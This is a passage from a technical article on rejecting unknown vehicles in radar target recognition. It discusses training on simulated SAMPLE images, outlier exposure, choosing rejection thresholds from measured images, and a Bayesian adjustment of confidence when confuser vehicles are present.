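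For an analyst, "unknown vehicle" is also a different finding from "unfamiliar image", which reflects the classifier's limits rather than the target. A detector with a single score can't distinguish the two. Erlygin and colleagues describe a related failure in civilian recognition systems. A damaged image of a known class can land so far from every known class that the system labels it as new with near certainty. They reduce the confidence of a rejection when the network's estimate of image quality is low. This may not help with radar, because a sharp measured image can still differ from every simulated one.

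### Rejection after training on simulated images

In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images. They included an out-of-library test, which used measured images of vehicles from outside the training classes. The networks were nearly 10% more effective than baseline methods at detecting these vehicles. Measures that help a network recognise vehicles in measured images, such as adding noise to the training images, can therefore also help it detect vehicles from outside its training classes. This makes sense if the measures reduce the shift between simulated and measured scores.

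A follow-up, *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues, 2021), added a large set of varied, unlabelled outlier images to the training. The method alters each outlier to make it harder to reject, then trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known types when shown it. On SAMPLE, the method nearly doubled detection performance over the baseline in some important settings, and it worked particularly well with purely simulated training images.

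If all the known vehicles in training are simulated and all the outliers are measured, outlier exposure can teach the network that anything with measured clutter and sensor noise is an outlier. The network can then reject real T-72s. The frog classifiers described earlier learned a similar false rule when only one class had real photographs. Adding simulated outliers, or measured images of some known vehicles, to the training set removes this shortcut.

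Hill (2024, cited by Flynn and colleagues) left the classifier unchanged and built a separate detector on its internal features. The detector fits Gaussian mixture models, which describe the familiar images as a sum of several bell-shaped clusters, and treats an image far from all the clusters as unknown. On SAMPLE+, detectors of this general design beat the baseline by more than 10 percentage points at rejecting clutter and confusers, without training on either. But clusters fitted to simulated images would still be in the wrong place for measured ones, so the threshold would need checking on measured images.

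More recent radar results are less encouraging. In the 2025 tests by Flynn and colleagues, the scores of known vehicles and new confusers overlapped heavily when the training set had no measured images, and averaging 25 networks barely separated them. With 250 measured training images, the scores from a single network still clearly overlapped. The two distributions were well separated only when 25 networks were averaged and the training set included the 250 measured images.

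### What measured images contribute to the threshold

An engineer can set the threshold without confusers, using measured images of known vehicles. With 50 such images, the threshold can go at the fifth-lowest score. By the same ranking argument as for prediction sets, a new image of a known vehicle from the same population then has at most a 5/51 chance (just under 10%) of scoring below the threshold. This method doesn't measure how many confusers will pass. In the example, the threshold would be about 6.7, and 53% of the confusers would pass.

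A single threshold for all types can still reject one type far too often. If the 3D model of the T-72 is worse than the others, measured T-72s will have the lowest scores and make up most of the rejections. Chen and colleagues judge each image partly against the class the network picked, using statistics from known images only. The same idea would suit vehicles whose 3D models vary in quality, but the statistics would have to come from measured images of each type.

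Target variants, by contrast, are a reason to loosen the threshold. A T-72 with different fuel tanks from the simulated one should still count as a T-72, which is why Lewis and colleagues included variants as well as confusers in their experiments. If the 50 measured images all show one variant, the threshold may be too strict for the others.

Estimating how many confusers a threshold will fail to reject requires measured images of them. Flynn and colleagues chose the threshold that maximizes the share of confusers correctly rejected minus the share of known vehicles wrongly rejected, so they needed measured images of both. With that rule, a single network was correct on 41% of all test images when trained without measured images and 71% when trained with 250, counting a rejected confuser as correct. The rule does not account for how common confusers are. If nine in ten vehicles are civilian,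 a stricter threshold would probably serve an analyst better.

The number of confuser types in a test matters more than the number of images. Suppose a detector reliably rejects all ten types it is tested on. Even if those ten were a random sample of the types in the field, the engineer could be 95% sure only that the detector would accept no more than 26% of all types. Test vehicles are rarely a random sample, and the confuser most like a T-72 may not be among them.

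Simulated confusers can partly make up for this, since a simulator can produce dozens of types. In the example, they would show that confusers score 1.2 points below known vehicles, and a few measured images of known vehicles would show that their measured scores average 8. The engineer could then calculate the correct midpoint, 7.4, without any measured confusers. This works only if the change of sensor lowers both groups' scores by the same amount, which the engineer can't confirm without measured confusers.

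Few radar studies have directly measured how confusers affect confidence. Zelnio, Ross and Bryant (2005), in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, added models of confusers and of score likelihoods to a target detector. For confusers outside its library, the detection rate rose from 40% to 65% at a false alarm rate of 10%. The typical (root mean square) error in the system's confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.09. Their demonstration predates today's neural networks, but Chakravarthy and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024.

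With score distributions for both groups, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an image with familiarity score $s$ shows a known vehicle:

$$P(\mathrm{known} \mid s) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,p_{\mathrm{known}}(s)}{(1-\pi)\,p_{\mathrm{known}}(s) + \pi\,p_{\mathrm{conf}}(s)}$$

Multiplying the classifier's calibrated confidence by the probability, given the score, that the vehicle is a known one gives a confidence that allows for confusers. For example, suppose a measured T-72 has a score of 8 and a confidence of 0.9, and there are equal numbers of known vehicles and confusers. Using the measured score distributions lowers its confidence to 0.61. Using the simulated ones lowers it to 0.14, because a score of 8 is more typical of a simulated confuser than of a simulated T-72.
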